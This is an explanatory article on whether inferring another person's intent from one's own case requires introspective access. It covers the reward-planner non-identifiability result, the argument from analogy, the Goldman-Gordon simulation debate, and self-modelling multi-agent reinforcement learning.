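# Introspective access as a precondition for inferring others' intent from one's own case

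## What does it mean to infer another's intent from one's own case?

Inferring another's intent from one's own case means using oneself as a model of the other person. An observer sees what someone does, asks "What would have led me to act that way?", and takes the answer as a guide to what the other person was after. Intent here means what an agent is trying to bring about by acting, as distinct from what the act causes. A driver who brakes to spare a dog, for example, may cause a collision without intending one. Philosophers came to the topic through the older question of how anyone can know that other people have minds at all. Psychologists study it as one way people predict each other, and computer scientists meet a version of it when they write programs that infer what a person wants from how that person acts. There is disagreement over whether observers must know accurately how they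 themselves decide, or whether they need only make the decision in imagination and see what results.

### One act, several intentions

Suppose an employer offers a worker £50 today or £60 in a month, and she takes the £50. She may prefer the £50 now because her rent is due on Friday. She may prefer the £60 but give in to the temptation of immediate cash. She may doubt that the employer will pay up in a month, or she may have misheard the offer. Someone who saw only her choice could defend any of these explanations, but how a friend should help depends on which is right. The friend would lend her money if she was short of rent, but would offer to look after her £50 if she had given in to temptation.

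Watching her for longer helps less than one might expect. Suppose the employer repeats the offer with a year added to both sides, £50 in twelve months or £60 in thirteen, and this time she waits for the £60. Hyperbolic discounting, in which value drops steeply over the first stretch of delay and more gently after it, can produce this reversal. If a sum A at a delay of D months feels worth A / (1 + kD), and k is 0.25, then £60 a month away feels worth £48 and loses to £50 in hand. A year further off, the £60 feels worth about £14.10 and the £50 only £12.50, so the £60 wins. Her choices fit two explanations equally well. She may want the larger sum but be too impatient to wait for it, as most people would conclude, or she may have no bias and value being paid on the day of the offer at £15.

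The ambiguity is whether a choice is explained by the agent's reward function or by its planner. A reward function describes numerically how much an agent wants each outcome. A planner is the procedure, including its biases and noise, that turns those wants into actions. Explaining the worker's choice by her rent attributes it to her reward function, while explaining it by temptation attributes it to her planner.

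Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's preferences from the way they act on them. Their setting is inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour. They assume the observer already knows the person's whole policy, meaning the action the person would take in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing. Even then, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the policy regardless. They also proved that for any planner capable of producing the policy, some reward function makes it do so.

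The same behaviour fits many different pairs of planner and reward function, a problem called non-identifiability. Researchers already knew of milder forms. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes neither the best course of action nor the order of preference, so that ambiguity is harmless. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has watched a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity that comes from unknown irrationality does not disappear this way. Mindermann and Armstrong use a theorem from earlier work on corrupted reward signals to show that a helper who picks some reward function that fits the behaviour and tries to maximise it cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst one possible.

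### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Mindermann and Armstrong found that some of the simplest accounts of the facts are absurd. They measured an account's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their finding counters the obvious reply that a sensible observer would prefer the simplest account and so dismiss the silly hypothesis of a planner that ignores what its owner wants, though that reply works in many branches of learning theory.

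Their argument relies mostly on three absurd accounts of the worker's behaviour, which they call degenerate. In the first, she is a perfect maximiser who gets one point for doing whatever she in fact does in each situation and none for anything else. Taking the £50 today was therefore what she most wanted, as were waiting for the £60 next year and every slip she ever made. In the second, she loathes everything she does, and her planner always selects what she likes least. In the third, she wants nothing, every outcome is worth zero to her, and she merely behaves in this way.

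The degenerate accounts are all short for the same reason. Any planner and reward function that fit the worker must together reproduce her policy, so no fitting account can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate account consists of the policy plus a few trivial instructions, so it is almost as simple as a fitting account can be. A realistic account must contain much more. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of anchoring, the bias in which an irrelevant number shifts a judgement. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. To describe a person's planner properly, one must know how strong anchoring is for that person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

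Any account of the worker's behaviour has a counterpart with the signs reversed, in which every like becomes a dislike and the planner avoids what the worker likes instead of pursuing it. Both accounts produce identical behaviour, and the reversed one is only a couple of symbols longer. So even an observer who had found the sensible account could not use simplicity to prefer it to one in which the worker wants the exact opposite.

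The same action can fit opposite wants even when the agent plans sensibly. An appendix to the 2017 preprint of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* gives the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house that only four tens can beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. If she wants his money, she has calculated that he is unlikely to have four tens and called to win. But she may want Bob himself and hope to flatter him with a big win, in which case she has concluded from his manner that he does have four tens and called to lose. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand, and under both, Alice acts sensibly given what she believes about Bob's cards. According to the appendix, an observer could in practice find out which she wants by watching her on other evenings, such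 as when she knew what Bob held, but doing so already relies on many assumptions about how people work.

Degenerate accounts have been proven to lie close to the minimum length, provided that the programming language used to measure length can express operations such as reversing a sign briefly. Nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language, and one could rig a language so that the true account of the worker was the shortest string. Mindermann and Armstrong argue from cases that realistic accounts are appreciably longer than degenerate ones, but they present this as a conjecture. The argument from the reversed twin does not depend on it. Other measures of simplicity do not seem to solve the problem either. Mindermann and Armstrong find that counting the program's running time as well as its length changes little. A rule that planner and reward function must be about equally complex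 would exclude the three degenerate accounts but would probably admit hybrids of them.

Yet people regularly infer each other's intentions, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share some starting beliefs that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that no observation of behaviour can supply. They call these beliefs about what counts as wanting, or as error, normative assumptions. One example is that grabbing what is in front of you is a lapse, and anyone who called the worker impatient was assuming this. The name recalls David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

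Inverse reinforcement learning commonly assumes noisy rationality, which means that a person picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Good options are then more likely than bad ones, and mistakes are random. An observer who assumes this about the worker will go wrong, because her mistakes are all in the same direction, and the observer will start to mistake her repeated impatience for a preference. Owain Evans and colleagues did better with programs that infer preferences while also looking for particular biases, such as hyperbolic discounting. The programs can do this because their designers specified what those biases look like.

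### What one's own case can supply

Most people's handiest source of such assumptions is themselves. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows where they come in:

P(goal | act) ∝ P(act | goal) × P(goal)

The probability that a person had a certain goal, given what they did, is proportional to the probability that someone with that goal would act that way, multiplied by the probability that the person had the goal to begin with. We can observe what the person did, but both of the probabilities being multiplied have to come from somewhere else.

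P(goal) is a belief about what people are likely to want. P(act | goal) looks more like a matter of fact, but it conceals the planner. To know how likely a person who wants the most money is to take £50 today, one must average over the ways in which that person might decide:

P(act | goal) = Σ P(act | goal, planner) × P(planner)

where the sum runs over all the planners the person might have. As Mindermann and Armstrong point out, without a P(planner) the quantity on the left is undefined. An observer who fills these gaps from personal experience has a self-derived prior: starting beliefs about another's goals and ways of deciding that an agent takes from its own case.

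Some invented figures show how much hangs on it. Let the worker have one of two goals, to meet an urgent need for cash or to end up with the most money, and let everyone agree that a person in urgent need would take the £50 with a probability of 95%. A patient observer, who always holds out for the larger sum and supposes that others decide likewise, thinks that someone who wanted the most money would take the £50 only 5% of the time. An impatient observer puts that figure at 60%. Observers may also differ about goals. One who is comfortably off might start with a 30% chance that the worker is in urgent need, and one who is often short of money might start with 80%. After seeing the same choice, they believe in the urgent need to these degrees:

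| Observer's own way of deciding | Comfortably off (starts at 30%) | Often short of money (starts at 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 89% | 99% |
| Impatient | 40% | 86% |

The patient, comfortable observer is nearly sure that the worker needed the money, because he would only have done the same out of need. His impatient neighbour, equally comfortable, thinks it more likely that she gave in to temptation. The two observers have seen the same thing and agree about what people want, and they differ only over how wanting leads to action.

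An observer can also assume that someone shares only their goals or only their way of deciding. A chess player who asks what she would do with the black pieces assumes that her opponent decides as she does but has an opposing goal. A parent with a crying baby assumes that the baby wants warmth and food much as adults do, but not that it plans like an adult. If these inferences require self-knowledge at all, the chess player needs to know how she gets from wants to actions, while the parent needs to know their own wants.

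A prior based on one's own case will usually rule out the degenerate accounts, since few people think of themselves as wanting nothing. It rules them out by adding normative assumptions, and whether accurate self-knowledge could ever replace those assumptions is a separate question. The assumptions also differ from person to person. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which choice in a gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

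### The argument from analogy

The argument from analogy infers that other people have minds from one's own case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* quotes the classic statement of it, by John Stuart Mill in 1865. Mill asks how he knows that the figures he sees walking and speaking have sensations and thoughts. He answers that they have bodies like his, which he knows in his own case to be a condition of having feelings, and that they behave in ways he knows "by experience to be caused by feelings" when the behaviour is his own. So they probably have feelings too.

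Mill wanted to show that other minds exist, whereas someone puzzled by the worker assumes she has a mind and wonders what is in it. The encyclopedia calls the everyday risk of misreading people a "thin" problem and the possibility that everyone else is an automaton a "thick" one. Inferring intent is a thin problem, but the reasoning takes the same form as Mill's, going from similarities in bodies and behaviour to similarities in the mental states behind them.

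The usual objection is that Mill generalises from a single case. Bryan Benham's *Analogies and Other Minds* quotes John Dupré, who compares the argument to meeting one radio and concluding that all hard rectangular objects make noise. Benham notes that people most often associate the objection with the American philosopher Norman Malcolm, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits it to Don Locke in 1968 and attributes a different objection to Malcolm ten years earlier. *Augustine on Reasoning from One's Own Case* reproduces the passage in which Malcolm says the argument's most fundamental error is to assume that one learns from one's own case what thinking and feeling are. Malcolm was following Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that if a word referred to something only I could inspect, any use that seemed correct to me would be correct, so the word would have no standard of use. If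 that is right, Mill has no concept of feeling to extend to anyone else. Malcolm's objection is less of a threat to inferences about intent, because an onlooker who wonders whether the worker wanted money now or more money later has already learned from other people what it is to want something, and is only asking which of the two the worker wanted.

The single-case objection is the more pressing one here, and defenders of analogy have answered it in several ways. A. J. Ayer replied that each person has observed their own mind many times and in many circumstances. Benham thinks this fails because the observations all come from one individual. He proposes instead that the strength of an analogy depends on how alike two things are in relevant respects, not on the number of cases. Chemists can learn about gold in general from a single lump because one lump is much like another. Alec Hyslop,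 another defender, rests the argument on the principle that like causes have like effects. If states of my body cause my mental states, similar states of your body should cause similar mental states in you.

Benham grants that this does not settle which similarities are relevant, which is most of the difficulty in inferring intent. The patient observer cannot tell from having a body like the worker's whether he has a planner like hers, and in the example he does not. How far one person can stand in for another depends partly on how much people vary, which is a statistical question.

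Robert Pargetter suggested doing without one's own case altogether. He argued that we believe in other minds for the same reason physicists believe in electrons, which is that they best explain what we observe. This argument also covers creatures quite unlike us, and it has many supporters as a case for the existence of other minds. Mindermann and Armstrong's result raises a problem for applying it to particular intentions. The hypothesis that a worker wants nothing and merely behaves as she does explains the observations perfectly, and simplicity alone cannot determine which explanation is best. Andrew Melnyk makes a related criticism of Pargetter, arguing that gross behaviour is not sufficient evidence unless one adds something one knows from one's own case.

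### Running a process and describing it

Knowing something from one's own case can mean quite different things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* describes two main accounts of how people read minds. In theory-based inference, a person predicts or interprets another from general beliefs about how minds work, such as the belief that people who are short of money take it early. In simulation, a person predicts or interprets another by running their own decision process on the other's supposed situation. The simulator imagines pretend states to match the other person's, say a rent bill and an offer of £50, makes a decision from them without acting on it, and expects the other person to decide the same way. Simulation is reliable if the two decision processes are similar and the pretend states match the real ones, and it requires no beliefs about how decisions work. Many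 researchers now think people use both methods.

Introspection is learning about one's own mental states or processes by a route that outside observers lack. Whether people have much of it is controversial. Some philosophers believe in a fairly direct inner channel. Others think that people work out their own attitudes much as they work out a stranger's, by interpreting behaviour and circumstances, with some extra evidence such as inner speech. Privileged access is knowing one's own states better than an equally informed outsider could. A private route does not guarantee privileged access, because someone's inner channel might be so poor that a well-informed friend would do just as well.

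A self-description is any statement or explicit model that an agent gives of how it decides, and it may be false. If the worker says that the delay mattered to her more than the extra £10, she is describing her decision weights, which are how much each feature of the options counts in a choice. She could be sincere but mistaken. Confabulation is a sincere explanation of one's own behaviour that is not based on what caused it. The standard reference is a 1977 review by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who described people giving fluent and reasonable motives for acts that had other causes.

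A person who confabulates may still simulate well. Suppose the worker took the £50 out of impatience but sincerely believes she needed it for the rent. When she imagines a colleague facing the same offer, her impatience affects the imagined choice as it did the real one, so she predicts that he will take the £50. She is right if he is like her. Alvin Goldman and Robert Gordon, two of the philosophers who developed the simulation account, disagree about whether she must look inward to say why he would take it. If she must, and she finds her own story about the rent, she will say that he needed the money.

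## Must one know how one decides, or is it enough to run the process?

Goldman thinks a person must introspect to get from a decision made in imagination to a conclusion about someone else, while Gordon thinks people do this without introspection. If Goldman is right, an observer with no introspective access could run a good simulation and still be unable to use the result.

### Goldman's three stages

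Luca Barlassina and Gordon divide Goldman's account into three stages in the 2017 revision of *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry first published in 1997. The observer first runs a simulation that produces a pretend mental state, then introspects and classifies that state, and finally judges that the other person is in a state of the same type. For example, Lisa sees disgust on John's face, feels something like disgust herself, recognises the feeling as disgust and concludes that John is disgusted.

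Goldman thinks Lisa cannot skip the middle stage, because having a feeling is different from having a thought about John. She might feel queasy and think her lunch caused it. To judge that John is disgusted, she must apply the concept of disgust to him, so she needs a way to get from the feeling to the concept. Defenders of theory-based inference hold that we identify a mental state by its typical causes and effects. Goldman cannot use this answer, because simulation was attractive precisely for not requiring general beliefs about how mental states work. As John Michael explains in *Simulation Theory With or Without Introspection*, Goldman gives up those generalisations but keeps the concepts, so he needs another way to apply them, and he turns to features that a person can detect from the inside. Michael adds that, on Goldman's account, a person needs concepts both to decide which beliefs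 and desires to pretend to have and to identify the state that the simulation produces.

For Goldman, introspection is a fairly mechanical process that takes the neural properties of a state as input and gives the state's category as output, with no reasoning in between. According to Michael, he tentatively proposes that people are sensitive to three features: how certain they are, how positive or negative the state is, and how the body feels. Hope, for example, is positive and uncertain, while despair is negative and nearly certain. Goldman does not suppose that every kind of state has its own inner marker.

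A mechanism like this would classify the product of a decision process without revealing anything about the process. Lisa learns that she is disgusted, and someone who imagines an offer of £50 learns that he has decided to take it but does not learn his decision weights. So even Goldman, who thinks introspection is indispensable, requires people to know only what they have decided, or what they believe or feel as a result, and not how they decide.

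Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who defends theory-based inference, doubts that introspection can do even this much. In *Simulation and Self-knowledge* (1996), he asks what a person recognises an intention *as*. If they recognise it as a state with certain causes and effects, then Goldman has accepted the theory-based view. The alternative is that they recognise it as a state with a distinctive feel, but Carruthers cannot find one. Someone who thinks "If the party is a bore I shall go to sleep" may be making a plan or a prediction. Carruthers would know at once which he meant, but he reports no difference in how the two feel.

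This counts against Goldman's earlier account, which relied on how states feel. It has less force against his later account, because a mechanism might respond to neural differences that nobody feels, and Carruthers himself allows that our cognitive systems could work that way. Carruthers's other objection also applies to the later account. Recognising an intention does not help explain an action until one knows what intentions lead to, and a child who had to learn this from her own case would be building a theory after all.

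### Gordon's ascent routine

Gordon thinks Goldman misdescribes the pretence. On Goldman's account, the observer imagines himself in the other person's place, identifies his own state, and transfers it to the other person. Gordon thinks the observer instead imagines being the other person, as an actor plays a part, so "I" refers to that person within the pretence. Whatever occurs to the observer in the role already stands for the other person's state of mind, so there is nothing to transfer.

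Gordon explains how the observer can then report the other person's beliefs by borrowing an idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Evans noticed in 1982 that people do not usually look inward to find out what they believe. If someone asks whether you believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield, you think about the two cities, and if you conclude that Manchester is bigger, you can say that you believe it. Gordon calls this an ascent routine, because the speaker climbs from a statement about the world to a statement about a mind. To find out whether the other person believes something, the observer runs the routine inside the pretence, asking from that person's position whether it is so. "Reporting O's beliefs is just reporting what is there," Gordon wrote in 1995, where O is the other person (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

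Barlassina and Gordon apply both accounts to one example. An observer knows Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. She wants to know whether he also believes that Fido enjoys watching television.

On Goldman's account, she imagines believing the two things that Tom believes and lets her own reasoning run on them, which produces an imagined belief that Fido enjoys watching television. Her introspective mechanism responds to the neural properties of this state and classifies it as a belief. She then judges that Tom has that belief.

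On Gordon's account, she imagines being Tom. As Tom, she accepts that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. She then asks whether Fido does, concludes that he does, and says "I believe that Fido enjoys watching television", where "I" means Tom. Throughout, she thinks about Fido and doesn't examine any of her own mental states.

Carruthers sees a gap in the last step of Gordon's version. An actor who says "I believe" on stage asserts nothing, and an observer who says it while pretending to be Tom has not yet asserted anything about Tom. Carruthers suggests on Gordon's behalf that people tend to swap the pronoun when they stop pretending, so that "I believe" becomes "Tom believes". The swap gives the right answer only if Tom reasons as the observer does. Carruthers thinks Gordon can accept this tacit reliance on similarity, since the observer needs neither introspection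 nor a prior concept of belief.

Goldman's account also implies that children should be able to attribute mental states to themselves before they can attribute them to others. Gordon expects the opposite order, because he thinks that attributing a state to oneself with full understanding means simulating someone who is simulating oneself. Neither prediction fits the reviews by the psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman that Carruthers cites, in which children made the same mistakes about themselves and about others and outgrew both together.

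### Running one's planning in reverse

In Tom's case the observer predicts by reasoning forwards from what Tom believes, whereas someone inferring intent reasons backwards from what a person did. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, who model this backward reasoning mathematically, named it inverse planning.

Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, argues that "inverse planning" could refer to two different procedures. An observer could invert her own planning by trying out goals in the system that plans her own actions until she finds one that would have led her to do what she saw. Or she could invert a theory of planning, using general beliefs about how people get from goals to actions to work out which goal best explains the act. Gordon calls the second procedure "inverse plan-theorizing" and thinks it is what Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed, since they set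 out to formalise an intuitive theory of mind. They acknowledged, however, that people who inverted their own planning would produce the same data.

An onlooker wonders whether the worker who took the £50 urgently needed cash or wanted the most money. If he uses a theory, he needs beliefs about how often people with each goal would take the £50, and if he draws those beliefs from his own case, they are beliefs about how he decides. If he runs his own planning instead, he doesn't need such beliefs. He imagines urgently needing cash and finds that he would take the £50. He then imagines wanting the most money and, being patient, finds that he would wait for the £60, so he rejects that explanation. An impatient onlooker would take the £50 in both cases, so he can't rule out either goal. Both onlookers get P(act | goal) from how they plan, whatever they believe about their own patience, so neither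 needs a description of how he decides.

Working backwards from action to goal also weakens Goldman's case for an introspective stage. In a prediction, the state that the observer attributes is the output, so he has to identify it. In inverse planning, he supplies a goal and compares the resulting action with the one he saw. He must remember that he supplied it as a goal and not as a belief, and to tell anyone what the worker wanted, he needs the concept of wanting. But he does not have to inspect the state to find out what kind it is.

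Gordon's main argument for simulation is that the brain already has a planning system, so storing a separate theory of planning would be wasteful. But economy is weak evidence of how brains work, and experiments that test whether people simulate are better evidence.

He applies the same argument to the inputs. He proposes that the planning system by default uses one set of facts for everybody, without marking who knows them. He calls this agent-neutral coding and compares it to video compression, in which each frame starts as a copy of the last and only the differences need storing. If a woman steps aside because there is a puddle in her path, we explain her step by the puddle, without referring to her beliefs. If a man absorbed in his phone walks straight into the puddle, we correct for this by disconnecting the puddle from the planning we do on his behalf. False beliefs take an extra step.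 If someone has moved a woman's treasure without her knowledge, we must disconnect the fact that it has moved and also add an invented fact, that it is still where she left it.

Gordon's observer never infers anything about someone else from a finding about himself. He uses the same inputs for both people because he has not changed them. Gordon accepts that this works best in small, close-knit groups, whose members agree about what is dangerous or desirable, and that the observer would have to make extensive corrections for people from distant cultures.

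### Does the routine reach wants and intentions?

Ascent routines suit belief because I can usually answer a question about what I believe by answering a question about the world. It is less obvious which question about the world I could answer to find out what I want. The worker might judge that £60 next month is better than £50 now and still take the £50.

Carruthers pressed this objection in 2011, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. He wrote that even if the routine works for belief, it is "very hard to see how one might extend it" to goals, decisions or intentions, let alone to wondering or fearing. This is one difficulty among several in the general debate about mindreading, but it matters much more to anyone inferring intent, because goals, decisions and intentions are what they are trying to find out.

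He had been more generous in 1996, when he accepted that people report their standing desires in much the way Gordon describes. But he thought Gordon could not explain how people know their passing thoughts, or their decisions as they make them. People need some behaviour to explain before they can simulate themselves, so the method could reveal a decision only after they had acted on it, and would never reveal one they didn't act on.

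Michael uses a baseball fan to illustrate the problem. Sammy says "The Yankees will win", and Gertrude hears that he says it in despair. She therefore expects him to react differently to a glass of champagne, or to news that the Yankees have lost, than if he had spoken in hope. Hope, despair and plain prediction all have the same content here, so Gertrude cannot tell them apart by asking, from Sammy's position, whether the Yankees will win.

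Goldman and others had raised the same criticism earlier, and Gordon replies to it in *Ascent routines for propositional attitudes* (2007). He concedes that his earlier account could not meet the criticism, and he drops a tacit assumption that he now considers unnecessary. On the revised account, a person reports an attitude by reusing the process that would generate a corresponding lower-level utterance, and Gordon offers a procedure for finding such an utterance for any attitude.

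Gordon's earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* shows how this might work for wants. A customer who tells a shop assistant "I want this one" expresses a desire without searching her mind for one. Young children first use "I want" to get things. Their words would generally be true if taken as reports, so the children acquire a reliable way of reporting wants without first learning to recognise them. Gordon thinks the same should hold when a person expresses someone else's attitude while pretending to be them.

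The reply extends the routine to intentions, because people express those too. An onlooker who imagines being the worker can say "I'll take the £50" and then change "I" to "she". But he already knew that she took it. He wants to know what she took it for, and he can learn only as much about that as people express when they act. A worker with rent to pay might say "I need it by Friday". A worker giving in to temptation would probably say "I'd rather have it now", and so would a worker who sincerely valued being paid today. Her words express her goal, but they don't settle whether her reward function or her planner explains the choice. Goldman's mechanism would not help either, since the temptation and the sincere preference could be equally certain, equally pleasant and much alike in bodily feeling.

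Michael proposes a compromise. He accepts Goldman's three features but thinks they can influence what people say and expect without anyone detecting them. He draws on experiments that Navindra Persaud and colleagues published in 2007. Participants beat chance on tasks while saying they were guessing, and then bet on their answers. They did not bet more when they were right, so whatever hunches guided their choices had no effect on their bets. In one version of a card game, participants first rated each pack's chances of paying out on a scale from −10 to +10 and said which they would choose if they could use only one. Their bets then matched their performance much better.

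Michael concludes that these participants became aware of their confidence by thinking about the packs and what they would do, not by looking into their own minds. The result favours Gordon on how people come to know such states. It also favours Goldman, as Michael partly admits, because participants could not use their confidence in betting until they were aware of it. Confidence is also closely related to belief, the case in which ascent routines were already most convincing.

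### Does simulation collapse into theory?

Goldman and Gordon assume that an observer can run a decision process without a theory of how it works. Daniel Dennett challenged this assumption in 1987. Someone who pretends to be a suspension bridge, and wonders what she will do when the wind blows, has to rely on what she knows about physics. Dennett saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different. If he is right, all supposed simulation is theory-based inference, and running the process can never be enough because the observer only has beliefs about the process and cannot run it.

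Goldman and Jane Heal, who had proposed her own simulation account in 1986, replied that people are much more like each other than like bridges. Everybody has a system for making decisions, but nobody has a part that sways in the wind as a bridge does. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols draw a comparison with aeroplanes, whose behaviour one can predict either from aerodynamic theory or by building and testing a model. People who simulate each other do not have to build the model, because they can use their own minds.

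Heal limits the method to cases where one state leads to another in a way that makes sense given what the person thinks. If you want sushi and believe you can order it by calling a certain restaurant, I can work out that you will call by imagining that I want and believe the same. But to predict how a drug will affect you, I need to know what the drug does. This limit is a problem for inferring intent, because the biases that hide a person's wants may not make sense in that way. For example, it is unclear whether the pull of immediate cash affects a decision more as a reason would or more as a drug would.

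Frank Jackson answered in 1999 that the appeal to similarity reintroduces the theory. If I can use myself as a model of you only because we are alike, I must assume that we are. I presumably derive that assumption from a general principle, such as that human beings are psychologically similar, and a general principle about minds is a theory, even if a short one.

Barlassina and Gordon reply that an observer must resemble the person she simulates but need not believe that she does. Salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure, and this doesn't depend on any knowledge of chemistry. Similarly, if the observer and the other person are alike, she will get the right answer even if she has never considered whether they are.

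That seems a good account of how simulation works but a poor guide to when to trust it. The patient onlooker runs his own planning and concludes that the worker needed cash, but he can't tell from this that she plans differently. Some philosophers, Goldman among them, count a true belief as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. They can say that an onlooker who plans as she does would know her intent without checking that they were similar. Still, an onlooker deciding whether to act on his simulation or ask her needs some evidence of how alike they are, which he can't get by simulating her again.

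### Four jobs for self-knowledge

Self-knowledge could help an observer choose the inputs to a simulation, label its output, distinguish their own goals from how they pursue them, or correct for differences between themselves and the other person. Running their own decision process without knowing how it works is enough for some of these tasks but not others.

No decision process chooses its own inputs. Sometimes an observer can use his own beliefs and desires unchanged, as when a tornado is approaching two people who have both heard the siren and each expects the other to run for cover. Where situations differ, the observer needs facts such as when the worker's rent is due, and introspection would not provide them because they are facts about her. Choosing inputs is harder when the observer works backwards from an act, since he could try endless goals, and Goldman accepts that some theory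 must guide the search. Observers may also start with what they tend to want themselves. They can do this without describing their wants, though someone who has never been short of money may not think of rent at all.

How much labelling the output needs depends on its use. An onlooker who only wants to predict the worker's choice needs no labels. He imagines taking the £50 and expects her to take it. To report what she believes, he can use an ascent routine. To report what she wants or intends, he needs something besides running the process, whether Goldman's classifying mechanism or the habit of expression that Gordon describes. None of these uses requires him to know how he decides.

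An observer cannot distinguish what he wants from how he pursues it just by running his own decision process. His reward function and his planner act together whenever he decides, whether the choice is real or imagined, and he sees only their joint result. An onlooker who finds that he would have taken the £50 does not learn whether he is impatient or places a value on being paid today, so he cannot say which is true of a worker exactly like him. Mindermann and Armstrong's result applies to his own choices as much as to the worker's, even if he imagines what he would do in every possible situation.

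Trying out different goals while leaving the planner alone avoids this problem only if the onlooker's mind already separates goals from planner in the right place. If his preference for getting money today is one of his goals, he sets it aside when he imagines wanting only the most money, and he waits for the £60. If it belongs to his planner, it stays, and he takes the £50. In this case he would need to know how he decides, and introspection might not tell him.

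Correcting for differences also takes more than running the process. An observer who makes no adjustment attributes his own mental states to everyone, as people do when they assume that others know what they know. Barlassina and Gordon describe someone who thinks one election candidate is obviously better and wonders how an acquaintance will vote. She recalls things he has said, and perhaps his clothes or diet, and tries to imagine being a person like that, who might prefer the other candidate. She has to hold back her own preferences, which takes effort, but all her evidence is about him. She also doesn't need to know exactly how she differs from him. An archer whose arrows keep landing to the left can aim further right without knowing what is wrong with her stance, and Gordon's observers likewise make corrections when someone's behaviour surprises them.

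Surprise is better evidence of what people know than of what they want. When a man walks into a puddle, an observer can tell that he was wrong about something in the man's situation or thinking. When the worker takes the £50, the patient onlooker is surprised only until he supposes that she needed the cash. That fully explains her choice, so he has no reason to suspect that she decides differently from him. He would have a reason if he knew that he was more patient than most people, which he could learn without introspection by comparing his choices with theirs.

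## How do artificial agents use themselves to infer another's goal?

An observer can try out goals in their own planning only if their mind represents goals separately from the rest of the planner. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) built a neural network this way in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Self Other-Modeling, draws partly on philosophical work on simulation, and they cite Gordon and Goldman. They frame the agent's task as the question, "what would be my goal if I had acted as the other player had?"

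### Self Other-Modeling, step by step

Each agent is a network that learns a game by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the network's weights so that rewarded actions become more likely. The network has three inputs: the state of the board from the position of whoever is about to move, that player's goal, and an estimate of the other player's goal. Its main output is a probability for each possible action:

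π = f(state, own goal, other's goal; θ)

Here π denotes the list of action probabilities and θ the weights. Suppose agent A plays agent B. Both see the whole board but not each other's goals.

1. A begins the game with equal weight on every goal B might have.
2. To choose its own move, A runs the network on its own position, its own goal and its best guess about B's goal.
3. Once B has moved, A runs the network again with the same weights, but from B's position. The guess about B now goes into the slot for "own goal", and A's real goal goes into the slot for "other's goal".
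4. The network's output is now a prediction of B's move. A compares it with the move B made and adjusts the guess to make that move more probable, usually ten times in a row. The weights stay as they are.
5. A takes whichever goal has come out on top and uses it to choose its next move.

After the game, A's own reward determines how the weights change. In terms of Bayes' rule, A searches for the goal that maximizes P(act | goal), and it considers only its own planner. In step 3, A also assumes that B has already inferred A's goal, because it enters its true goal as B's estimate.

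The procedure doesn't give A a description of how it plays. A uses its own network to work out which way to adjust the guess, but this is mostly a convenience. With five possible goals, A could instead run the network five times and compare the results.

### How well it worked

Raileanu and colleagues used three small grid games. In the coin game, each of two partners has a secret colour. Both gain from coins of either secret colour and lose from coins of any other colour. In the recipe game, two opponents compete for ingredients too scarce for both to finish their recipes. In the door game, one player must stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through to a goal.

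Self Other-Modeling was tested against four other networks. One had no model of the other player, two learned to predict the other player's actions without representing a goal, and one was given the other player's true goal, as an upper bound. In the recipe game, Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of its games against the three networks that weren't given the goal, which won 15–20%, but it lost heavily to the one that was. It also beat those three in the coin game and, by a smaller margin, in the door game. Across the games, the agents correctly inferred the other player's goal and kept to that inference until the end in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

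The coin game shows why an explicit goal helped. The two action-predicting networks correctly predicted about half of their partner's moves, but they picked up as many coins in the harmful colour as in their partner's colour because they could not make use of their partner's goal.

In the door game, an agent can use its own policy to interpret a partner who is heading for a switch only if it has learned to head for switches itself. Raileanu and colleagues therefore drew the players from a pool of five and hid their identities, so that no agent could benefit from specialising in one role.

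The agents needed no self-description, but their designers supplied a list of possible goals and a separate input for the goal, and made the reward depend on that input during training. These choices settled in advance what counts as wanting something and what counts as a way of pursuing it. Behaviour cannot supply that kind of normative assumption. If B stayed near the walls because it liked them, A could never infer this, because no setting of the goal input represents liking walls. The other players were also much like A. Even the recipe game's opponents, which had a different design, had first learned to make recipes on the same easier version of the game. Raileanu and colleagues left the study of partners who differ from the self to future work.

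### What has followed

Later work extended the approach from goals to rewards. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn a model of its own rewards and apply it to what happened to the others. It then used the results to decide how much weight to give the others' interests. This method estimates how good an outcome was for another agent, which is not quite the same as what that agent was trying to bring about. In one game, some agents must lose a point to pull a lever so that others can leave by a door and earn ten. Agents that learned only from their own reward never pulled the lever. The best self-referencing agents reached the highest possible group score, as did agents that could see each other's true rewards.

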